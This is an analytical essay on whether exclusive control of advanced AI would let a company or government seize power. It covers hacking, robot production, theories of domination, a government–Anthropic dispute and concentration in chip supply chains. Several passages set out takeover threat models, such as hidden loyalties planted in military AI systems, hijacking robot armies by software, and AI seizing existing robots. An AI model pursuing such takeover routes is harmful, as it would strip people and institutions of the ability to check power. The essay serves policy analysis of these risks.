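The first step depends on whether leads compound, but even if they do, the other two steps don't automatically follow. A company might be years ahead in AI research and own no weapons. The doctrine also assumes that the people who build superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain internally stable. Its leaders could then take what it had built to use against rivals and use it against its own citizens.

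### Hacking grows with computing power

Patel names superhuman hackers and robot armies together, but a lead in AI would produce the hackers much sooner because hacking is entirely software work. A developer whose model hacks better than any human can run as many copies as its processors allow, and Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions. MacAskill argues that AI will speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Software work mostly falls in the first group, and models such as Anthropic's Mythos already have some of this hacking ability.

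An actor far ahead of everyone else in hacking could read other governments' secrets and interrupt services that whole countries depend on. It is less clear that it could govern anybody. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attackers did not gain control of the nuclear program, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching. To rule through hacking, an actor would have to stay in control for months while its victims disconnected machines, restored backups and sent messengers. The victims would also still have soldiers, whom the actor could not control by hacking.

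That last protection weakens as armies automate. Whoever controls the software of a robot battalion may control the battalion. Replacing soldiers with robots therefore removes a check on an army's own leaders and gives outsiders more to capture. Hacking alone might be enough for a coup, though only in a country that had already built the robots and networked them insecurely.

### A robot army needs an industrial base

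Computing power cannot be turned directly into robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, but most were factory machines that could not control a street. Small drones are easier to make. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could produce four million a year. Yet the front in Ukraine moved only slowly in 2025, even though both sides used drones in enormous numbers. Most frontier AI companies do not make weapons or robots in large numbers. Elon Musk, who runs both xAI and the carmaker Tesla, comes closest to having both the models and the factories.

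Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that physical production would be the main constraint. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, he suggested that a rich company with superintelligence would buy car factories or partner with their owners, then convert the plants to make robots, since cars and robots probably use similar parts and materials. The plants would make mining, construction and factory robots as well as humanoid ones, and those robots would build more factories. He compares this to the way countries at war convert civilian factories to make weapons.

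The car industry made about 92 million vehicles in 2024, roughly 170 times the number of industrial robots installed that year. Somebody who started with the world's whole robot output and wanted to reach the scale of the car industry would have to double production a little more than seven times. The time this takes depends on how long each doubling lasts:

| Growth in robot output | Time to grow 170-fold |
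|---|---|
| Doubling every year | About 7.4 years |
| Tripling every year | About 4.7 years |
| Doubling every month | About 7.4 months |

Kokotajlo says that the computing power used to train AI has grown about threefold a year without a war economy or superintelligent managers, and he expects the number of robots to grow faster. He proposes doubling every few weeks as the upper limit for a fully automated economy, because grass can double that fast with sun and a little water. Grass shows that the laws of physics permit such growth, but it is poor evidence about factories, which need motors, smelters, power stations and chips from Taiwan. Nobody has yet run a fully automated economy, even a slow-growing one. A government would have several years to notice and intervene if the economy doubled yearly, but might have only several months if it doubled monthly.

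Kokotajlo's own plan also relies on people at first. He expects the company to pay millions of workers, many of them unskilled, while a superintelligence watches through their phones and tells them which part goes where. These workers could walk out, as Berlin's did in 1920. Governments could also step in. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the powers the US government already has over private defense contractors. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, controls what they may share with foreigners, puts its own staff in their plants, and can invoke the Defense Production Act. A company trying to build an army would have to overcome all of these obstacles before the army could protect it.

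Taking over weapons that a state already owns would be much quicker. An AI company might do it through hidden loyalties in the systems it sold to the military, or by hacking. A president would need neither, because he already commands the weapons. An exclusive lead in AI therefore gives a head of state a shorter path to dictatorship than it gives a chief executive, at least until companies own much more hardware. In the same paper, Bostrom warns that advanced AI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, most of which governments do now.

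### Whether intelligence is enough

Skeptics doubt that superior intelligence would give anyone control, since generals command armies even though physicists are presumably cleverer on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the point more formally. It breaks a catastrophe into a chain of events and requires separate evidence for each link, so an outstanding result on a cognitive task is not evidence for the whole chain. The paper is about extinction and the permanent loss of human influence, but a takeover by a company has a similar structure. The company would have to acquire the capability, get access to weapons or institutions, overcome resistance, and then keep what it had taken.

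Other skeptics accept that AI will do a large share of human work but deny that it will produce weapons that would let one actor defeat all the others. Amadori and colleagues call this the replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect the economy and the balance of power to remain recognizable, though they may still worry a great deal about concentrated wealth or mass manipulation.

Amodei answers the objection that an AI has no body by arguing that it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or speed up the design of new ones. He adds that it may not even need them, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He is discussing AI that acts on its own, but the reply applies equally well to AI that acts for a company. The comparison with physicists is also incomplete, because a brilliant physicist is one person, whereas the owner of a million copies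 of an AI has a workforce that never disagrees about the plan. Generals have power because many people act together on their orders, and the copies could do the same for their owner.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés had steel, horses and guns, and he took the Aztec capital within about two years of landing. But he set out with only some hundreds of Spaniards, and he won with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Without those allies, his modest technological lead would very likely not have been enough.

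The human helpers Amodei describes could therefore still refuse, unless they did not know what they were helping with. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were building an atomic bomb. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. The secret held for years, but a wartime government was paying for the work and could punish anyone who talked. A company that tried to raise an army in the same way would also have to keep the secret from the government.

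## Why private control is objectionable, and whether public control is better

A company with a long lead in AI would most likely sell its technology, obey the law as its lawyers interpret it, and become extremely rich without ever trying to raise an army. Some people would still object to its position. One objection is lack of authorization, since nobody elected the people making the decisions. Another is domination, which in republican political theory (the tradition that looks back to Rome and Machiavelli, not the American party) means subjection to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. The most practical objection is that people with unchecked power will eventually abuse it. Patel's reply that many companies will compete answers some of these objections much better than others.

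### Decisions that nobody authorized

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power over others as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires when they cannot do the same in return. In his view, good intentions alone do not justify such power. Those who hold it must also be the right people to decide, and must follow fair procedures so that those affected can understand and contest decisions. Lazar argues that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them.

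Lazar's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. To work properly on iPhones and Android phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed for the purpose. The two companies chose a decentralized design, which protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar objects that two companies weighed privacy against public health for everybody, when that was a job for the health authorities of democratic countries. He sets aside whether they chose well.

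Apple and Google compete fiercely in phones, so this objection applies even without a single actor, provided the companies together cover nearly everyone and settle on the same rule. A third company would have helped if it had sold a large share of the world's phones and offered health authorities a different design. Similarly, if six AI developers had nearly identical policies on what their models may say about an election, voters would in effect have one policy, set by people they never elected.

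But companies often make important decisions without a mandate. Drug makers choose which diseases to study, and supermarkets choose which towns to serve. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand has weak grounds because it does not answer any real need for legitimacy. He also thinks wider participation would duplicate existing governance, consume resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral blind spots of its own, and be the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

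To illustrate the complaint about resources, suppose citizens' panels reviewed every major training decision. Retired people and professional activists could attend far more of them than a nurse on night shifts could. The objection about legitimacy has some force when a company only designs a product, since the company cannot fine or imprison anybody, but it has less when the product determines what a health ministry can do.

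Himmelreich concludes that the administrative and executive parts of government should be more democratic, not that companies should decide. This is compatible with Lazar's complaint, because the health agencies that Apple and Google overrode are among those parts. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to skeptics more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that they think look plausible but rest on misconceptions, though they allow that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.

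"Democratizing AI" often means giving many people access to it. An essay in New Global Politics objects that democracy requires a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions, which access alone does not provide. This matters for the multipolar reply because millions of people can use open-weight models without getting a vote on what developers build next.

A legislature can also authorize people whom nobody elected. Congress gave the Federal Reserve wide discretion over interest rates, and many American states let private electricity companies hold local monopolies if public commissions approve their prices. An AI company working under a similar law would have at least some authorization. The objection therefore applies mainly to companies that decide public questions without such authorization, and much less to private ownership itself.

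### Living at a company's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop the idea of domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere, "with impunity and at will," in choices the other is in a position to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard illustration, a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, this slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns to please his master. Republicans think this is plainly wrong, because the slave's choices still depend on his master's mood, and his skill at managing that mood is evidence that he is dominated.

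*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies Pettit's conditions to online advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behavior because an algorithm might. The stakes here are trivial, but they would be much higher for a hospital whose diagnoses, staffing and accounts all ran on one company's models. Its managers would probably hesitate to criticize the company in public, even if the company had never threatened anyone.

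A company can have some influence over people without being their master. Lazar suggests asking how strongly it can affect a person, how much of that person's life it can affect, and how many people are in the same position. A company has little power over a user if its chatbot refuses to draw a celebrity, but it would have a great deal if the chatbot handled the user's schooling, banking and legal defense. Small effects can also add up. A company that could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent might decide a close election, even though no single voter would have much to complain about.

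The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that domination adds anything to the ordinary risk of interference. They might say that if a company will almost certainly never misuse its position, its customers are almost entirely free. Republican theorists usually answer that the two views recommend different remedies. Someone worried only about risk could be satisfied with a more trustworthy chief executive, whereas Pettit would want to reduce the executive's power over customers, whatever his character. Pettit's remedy seems safer for AI, because companies change hands. Lazar notes that Twitter's new leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change with its owner.

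Competition could also reduce a company's power to dominate people. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2013) argues that competitive markets restrain economic power much as the separation of powers restrains political power. His worst case is a town with one employer, which roughly describes Butte, Montana, under the Anaconda Copper Mining Company. A worker there who displeased a manager had nowhere else to go. In an ideal labor market, the worker could leave without being worse off, so an employer who mistreated people would lose them. American hospitals fall between these two cases. Even a large city may have only a few, and they often coordinate nurses' pay, calling it "wage standardization." Taylor thinks that any degree of market power may create opportunities for domination.

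A frontier with three or six developers looks more like the hospitals than like the ideal market. A customer can leave one developer only if another offers a comparable model on different terms, and if the customer can move its data and procedures without ruinous expense. The number of developers is little evidence of whether these conditions hold.

Even a perfect market in AI would protect only those who buy it. A bank could change its supplier, but a loan applicant rejected by the bank's AI could not, because she never chose the supplier. Hamilton discusses a version of this case from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated decisions could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will and takes discretion away from officials who may be tired, hungry or prejudiced. But they think this would happen only if the bank's customers could challenge the decisions and its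 officials answered equally to all citizens. More competition among AI suppliers would not give the applicant either of these protections.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar case about work. In the preface to EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she restates the thesis of her 2017 book, that American employers are "dictators of their workplaces" whose power reaches into employees' off-duty lives. The United States has millions of employers, so if she is right, domination can survive in an extremely multipolar market. Philosophy Break quotes her conclusion that workers need "some kind of institutionalized voice at work."

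Taylor trusts voice less than exit. He fears that unions and intrusive regulators would become new masters, and would rather give workers money, perhaps an unconditional basic income, so that they could afford to quit. This is a reasonable answer to a bad employer, but a weaker one to AI that schools, banks and courts have all adopted, because people with a basic income would still need those institutions. They would need to be able to contest decisions, whether or not they could also change suppliers.

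Taylor also reports that Pettit dislikes the strategy of setting one private power against another, because it may reduce arbitrary interference but will never eliminate it. This bears directly on multipolarity, since rival AI companies that hold each other in check do so for their own reasons. They might stop any one company from dictating to the others while each remained free to dictate to the people who depended on it.

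### Abuse and takeover

Objections based on consequences require evidence about how very powerful companies behave. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* briefly mentions the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as examples of companies capturing the state or acquiring some of its features. The East India Company held a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the early 19th century it governed much of India and had an army of roughly 200,000 men.

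The company had rivals throughout its rise, including similar Dutch and French companies, but their competition did not protect the people of Asia. In 1621 the Dutch company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to secure a monopoly on nutmeg. English merchants were competing for the same nutmeg, which gave the Dutch a reason to hurry. Either company could dominate a much weaker population without being the only powerful actor in the world.

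But neither company came close to ruling the world or even overthrowing the government at home, because other companies and the European states stood in the way. The fear of a takeover therefore depends on exclusivity far more than the other objections do. An actor planning a takeover needs rivals who cannot resist, and a competitor with comparable AI could expose the plan or help the victims fight back. Several companies could conspire, but they would have to trust one another to share what they gained. Patel's conditional addresses this fear, and his forecast of many competitors answers it well if the forecast is right.

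Two trading companies with armies are not a representative sample of monopolies. AT&T controlled most American telephone service for much of the 20th century and never tried to govern anybody. But AT&T was regulated and had no soldiers, so its record is weak evidence of how a company that outgrew its regulators would behave. The historical record shows only that companies able to rule people at a profit have sometimes done so, with or without competitors.

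### Using a capability and refusing to sell it

A company whose model hacked better than any human could use the model, decline to sell it to the government, or sell it and later switch it off. Using it to break into other people's computers would clearly be an exercise of power over those people, and every objection to private control would apply. If the company declines to sell, the government can still do everything it could do before. Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, judged against a baseline that depends on the context, and a buyer normally has no claim to a product its owner would rather keep. Switching off a system an army relies on comes closer to interference, because the army may have given up its alternatives while relying on it.

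Wiblin relies on this distinction in answering the charge that Anthropic had acted undemocratically. He argues that commanding the armed forces gives elected leaders no right to ruin citizens who refuse to supply the military. He grants Luckey, who objected to executives making military policy, that an army has practical reasons to want suppliers without moral qualms, and that this could justify ending the contract. But he points out that, within about a month, the government had accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had supposedly found intolerable in Anthropic's. He also suggests that a far-sighted secretary of defense might even welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor.

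Others had called it hypocritical to demand government oversight of AI for years and then object when the government took charge. Wiblin compares calling for oversight to supporting a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and demanding bribes to let people through, the law's supporters can object without contradicting themselves.

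Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also judged the refusal and the punishment separately. In a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026), he was willing to concede that the department could reasonably ask for "all lawful use." He objected that it had then set out to destroy a company for declining its terms, and noted Anthropic's allegation that officials were phoning its customers to urge them to leave. Roberts put the government's side, saying that the department is responsible for keeping Americans safe and that one could ask why a private company should dictate the limits of that work.

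Wiblin's argument works best for individuals. Forcing a programmer to build weapons resembles conscription, but governments have long restricted companies' freedom to choose their customers. Railroads and electricity companies must generally serve anyone who pays, largely because their customers have nowhere else to go. Taylor cites the political theorist Richard Dagger, who imagines a seller whose apples are the only food available. That seller can make other people obey by refusing to sell.

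Democratic theory therefore gives little reason to object to a company's refusal when other suppliers exist, and more reason as they disappear. If only one company could supply a capability that the country needed to survive, its refusal would amount to control over national defense. Even then, the theory would favor a general law that the legislature had debated and the company could challenge in court, rather than a secretary's threat against one named company.

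### The same tests for a government monopoly

Government control does best on authorization. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can set the terms on which an agency may use AI. But an election fills offices whose powers the law already limits, and voters do not approve in advance every use that officials may find for a new technology. Lazar's requirements about purpose and procedure apply to a president elected by a large majority as much as to a company's unelected chief executive.

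The phrase "all lawful use" does not settle the matter either, because someone has to decide what is lawful, and Ball thinks that in practice the administration does so until a court stops it. He adds that a missile contract contains no such phrase. He also notes that much of national security law does not count analyzing purchased data, which Amodei had objected to, as surveillance. AI therefore expands officials' power here without a vote.

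An American election also does not authorize anyone to act for people in other countries. In 1858, the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company. Control became public, but the new government answered to a Parliament that Indians did not elect, and famine killed millions of Indians under its rule in the 1870s. For people abroad, an American government monopoly on transformative AI might differ less from a company's monopoly than Americans would expect.

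The option to leave protects people less against domination by a government than by a company, since leaving a country is usually much harder than leaving a supplier. Citizens therefore depend on being able to contest what officials do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's conditions for this are that officials give reasons the public can debate, everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums, such as courts, hear the objections. A democracy that met these conditions would dominate its citizens far less than a company that met none would dominate its customers, even if the democracy interfered more often.

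Secrecy undermines all of these conditions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel recalled that the National Security Agency, part of the department, collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret court order. The agency relied on the 2001 Patriot Act, reasoning that some of the records might prove relevant to a future investigation. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. The public learned of the phone records order later that year because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection.

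Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment publicly, and the company knew what it had suffered and could afford lawyers, so a court was able to hold the measures unlawful within six months. A citizen secretly placed on a watch list by a classified model would have none of these advantages.

Courts also need reasons they can review. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American administrative law still assumes human officials in its standards for delegating authority, giving reasons and reviewing decisions. A judge can ask an official why she denied a benefit, but the official may have no reason to give if she followed a model whose workings nobody understands. The paper proposes adapting the separation of powers and federalism to AI, although it acknowledges that this plan presupposes a state capable of distributing power.

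Legislatures and states have the same difficulty. Congress can refuse to fund an AI project only if enough of its members know what the project does. State and local governments run most of the country's police forces and elections, which gives them real independence from Washington. But a governor could do little about a federal system in a classified data center, and even less if state agencies relied on the same system. To restrain a government monopoly, these institutions would need legal access to the AI, people able to inspect it, and a way to stop it. Amodei proposes, for example, that a court or a legal review panel might control an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

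The danger of abuse is in one respect greater with a government. A private monopolist in a functioning state is subject to a government stronger than itself, at least until it outgrows that government. A government with a monopoly on transformative AI would already control the army, the police and the tax office, and only its own branches could restrain it. But those branches have centuries of practice at this, while most companies have no comparable internal checks. Frank Lovett, a republican theorist whom Taylor quotes, warned in a discussion of workplace regulation that a state strong enough to police every private relationship "might itself become a great source of domination."

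Patel extends this suspicion to regulation that stops far short of a monopoly. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a would-be despot could use them against any developer. A model that told users the president's tariffs were misguided could count as manipulative, and one that refused to help with mass surveillance could count as a security threat. Careful drafting could reduce this danger. Anthropic's legislative proposal, for instance, would let the government block models only for four specified risks and would add safeguards against political favoritism.

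Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies," and that each needed checks and balances. He also wrote that AI companies need more accountability and separation of power than private firms usually have. Amodei has an obvious interest in resisting a government takeover of his company, but in the same essay he calls for the government to have the power to block the release of models like his own.

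### Whom the public trusts

Americans seem to distrust the government and companies about equally on AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, and majorities of them lacked confidence in the government (53%) and in companies (55%). Because Pew asked about the government regulating AI and companies building it, the figures do not measure which of the two people would choose as the sole owner of a very powerful system. They also predate the 2026 dispute.

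People outside the United States have less reason to trust an American monopoly, and many do not. In a Pew survey of more than 28,000 adults across 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which more people favored company restrictions on military use than opposed them. It comes closest to addressing the dispute, but he gives neither the exact question nor the number of respondents. A person could also distrust a company and still support its right to set limits, because they want someone to be able to refuse the Pentagon.

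*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a panel of 29 European experts, including policymakers and researchers, in two rounds in mid-2024. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about the concentration of power, compared with 46% for disinformation. Only 22 people took part in that round, so 55% is about a dozen people, and just two of the 22 worked in industry. The panel also considered greater citizen participation in governing AI desirable but not very likely.

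## How many independent suppliers make the chips and run the data centers

Competition can restrain AI companies only where it exists. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel forecast many competitors at each layer but gave no date, so the state of today's market cannot prove him wrong. But we can work out how far each layer is from his forecast, whether the gap is shrinking, and how long a newcomer would need to enter.

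### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Three firms with 80%, 10% and 10% give 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. Five equal firms give 5 × 400 = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.5 for the three-firm market and 5 for the five-firm market. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800.

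The index does not measure whether the other firms could take over the leader's customers. Two telephone networks with spare capacity could replace each other within days, while two shipyards with full order books could not, even if both pairs had the same index. So it also matters how long it would take to replace a supplier, either by expanding a rival or by starting a new company.

Another measure is the smallest number of firms that could stop every developer by refusing to supply them. If three companies make a part and any one of them could supply the whole market, all three would have to refuse, whereas a sole maker could stop every developer alone. How soon a refusal would affect developers depends on the product. A data center that can't get new processors, for example, keeps running on its old ones for years.

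### One lithography company and one dominant foundry

Printing the finest patterns on a chip takes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Inside the machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Nikon and Canon, which compete with ASML in older kinds of lithography, gave up on EUV. ASML delivered its first test machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019.

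ASML's main potential rival is a Chinese state project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China has spent heavily, hired former ASML engineers and could study ASML's older machines. A company starting with none of these advantages would probably need well over a decade.

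More companies fabricate chips, but one dominates. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) at 75% of foundry revenue, followed by Samsung at 6%, China's SMIC at 5%, Taiwan's UMC at 4% and the American company GlobalFoundries at 3%. TSMC had 65% in the second quarter of 2024, so fabrication has been moving away from Patel's forecast.

These shares understate TSMC's importance to AI because they include simple chips for cars and household appliances. *AI Chip Components*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for the 5- and 3-nanometer processes, which most AI processors use. If TSMC made 90% of these chips and one rival made the rest, the index would be 8,200. TSMC also controls nearly all the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory.

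Samsung and Intel are the rivals most likely to catch up with TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both brought out devices made with the next process, 2 nanometers, in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's a phone processor, each for the company's own products, and a large AI processor is much harder to make without a flaw. A standard formula estimates the share of flawless chips as *e* raised to the power of minus area times defect density. If a process leaves 0.2 random defects per square centimeter of silicon, the formula gives 82% for a phone chip of one square centimeter and only 20% for an AI processor of eight. Manufacturers can salvage some flawed processors by switching off the damaged parts, but a foundry with a high defect rate is still at a serious disadvantage in AI. Counterpoint Research thinks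 Samsung must raise the share of its chips that are usable to win orders for advanced chips. Samsung did win one notable contract in 2025, worth $16.5 billion, to make AI chips for Tesla.

Even TSMC, the leading manufacturer, takes years to open a new plant. It announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with IBM's technology and large government subsidies, planned to begin mass production in 2027. Five years is therefore an optimistic estimate for a new entrant to reach mass production. Customers could move to Samsung or Intel sooner, but they would have to redesign their chips for another company's process, and Samsung and Intel would need the capacity to make them. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC's own 5- and 3-nanometer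 lines were full.

### Memory, where three suppliers were scarcer than one

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Only three companies make it in large quantities. Park (2026), in *Samsung Electronics' second-quarter HBM share jumps from 21% to 33%*, gives Counterpoint's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

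HBM market shares can change quickly. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung recovered with the new HBM4 generation, for which it used a more advanced memory process than its competitors and made the bottom chip of the stack in its own foundry. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, also describes the recovery, and Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reports that Samsung may soon take first place. HBM is closer to Patel's picture than fabrication is, because a company that fell behind caught up in the next generation.

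Buyers could not easily do without any one of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found all three effectively sold out in May and projected that the shortage would last through 2027. If SK Hynix stopped deliveries, Samsung and Micron would have to roughly double their combined output to make up for it.

A company starting from nothing would need much longer than Samsung did. China's CXMT, founded in 2016, is the most successful recent entrant in ordinary computer memory (DRAM), the technology on which HBM is built. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. Reaching that share took a decade and a lot of state support, and HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the memory chips have to be stacked and connected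 vertically.

The number of companies that make a part is a poor guide to how scarce it is. Epoch AI found that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest constraint. Advanced processor silicon was easier to get throughout, although TSMC made nearly all of it and three companies shared the HBM market. Silicon was easier to get because more of it went to products other than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of the advanced silicon. Phones and computers used much of the remaining silicon, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid a phone maker, whereas to get more HBM it had to outbid another AI company or wait for a new factory.

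That cushion will shrink as AI takes a larger share of TSMC's output, and Epoch AI expects advanced silicon to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. TSMC would then have to choose among AI companies much more often than it has so far.

### Four American processor designers and Huawei

Designing a processor does not require a factory, so more companies can try it than can try manufacturing. Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the computing power that the main designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI processor of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, or 65.5% of the total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

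These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same unit, reports that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and that its Amazon estimates are the least certain. The unit compares chips by their theoretical peak speed, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

Google and Amazon have built their chips mainly for their own data centers. Other companies could rent time on these chips, but those that wanted to own chips had to buy them from another supplier. Without Google and Amazon, Nvidia's share in that quarter rises to 89% and the index rises from about 4,800 to about 8,000. The gap between the figures with and without the two companies should narrow, because Google has begun selling its chips, called TPUs, to outside customers. Epoch AI names Anthropic as one of these customers for 2026.

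Google, Nvidia's main rival, put its first TPU into use in 2015, after 15 months of work. That chip could only run models that had been trained on other hardware. Google needed several more generations of chips and years of software work before it had a full alternative to Nvidia. Any developer that switches must also rewrite code that it tuned for Nvidia's chips. A rich company might therefore have a useful processor of its own in two years, but it would probably need five or more to match Nvidia fully.

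Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all have their main AI processors made at TSMC and buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three companies. A fifth American designer would compete with them for the same parts. It would give developers more choice of processor but would not increase the number of chips TSMC can make.

### The owners of computing power and their tenants

Data centers are the least concentrated of the physical layers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google had the most, with about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs made up about three quarters of its holdings. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends on how the other four companies divide their 46%, but it must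 lie between roughly 1,150 and 1,850 if no owner outside the five has more than 5%.

The companies that develop the best-known models mostly rent the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Meta, one of the largest owners of computing power, also rents some. Among the developers that were not part of a larger company, only xAI owned most of the computing power it used, and SpaceX has since bought xAI.

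Companies that rent data centers can choose among several owners, sometimes including their own competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's merged company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as its user. This is good evidence that owners will rent to rivals when it pays, though Musk could presumably choose not to renew the contract when it ends.

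Newcomers can also build data centers. xAI says it got Colossus 1 running in 122 days, in an empty factory building. But the record for the most computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, so a record holder that stopped building would have half the new record after seven months and less than a third after a year. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, and building is very expensive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five big owners were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in as cash.

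A developer that cannot afford its own data center may still be able to rent one, because the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Recommendation systems at Meta and Google, for example, use a good deal of it. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. If they do, a new developer that needs a large block of processors would have to take it from one of them or pay for new construction.

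### Why the layers cannot be averaged

The table compares the layers using the latest available shares for each. The last two columns exclude China's separate suppliers.

| Layer | Index | Equal firms with the same index | Who would have to refuse to stop new supply | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 1 | ASML | Well over a decade |
| Foundries, all processes (Q3 2026) | About 5,700 | 1.8 | TSMC, for nearly all AI processors | Five years or more |
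| High-bandwidth memory (Q2 2026) | About 3,900 | 2.6 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About a decade; less for an existing memory maker |
| AI processors (Q4 2025) | About 4,800 | 2.1 | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Two years for a usable chip, five or more to match Nvidia |
| Ownership of computing power (Q4 2025) | 1,150 to 1,850 | 5 to 9 | Dozens of owners | Months to a few years, given money and electricity |

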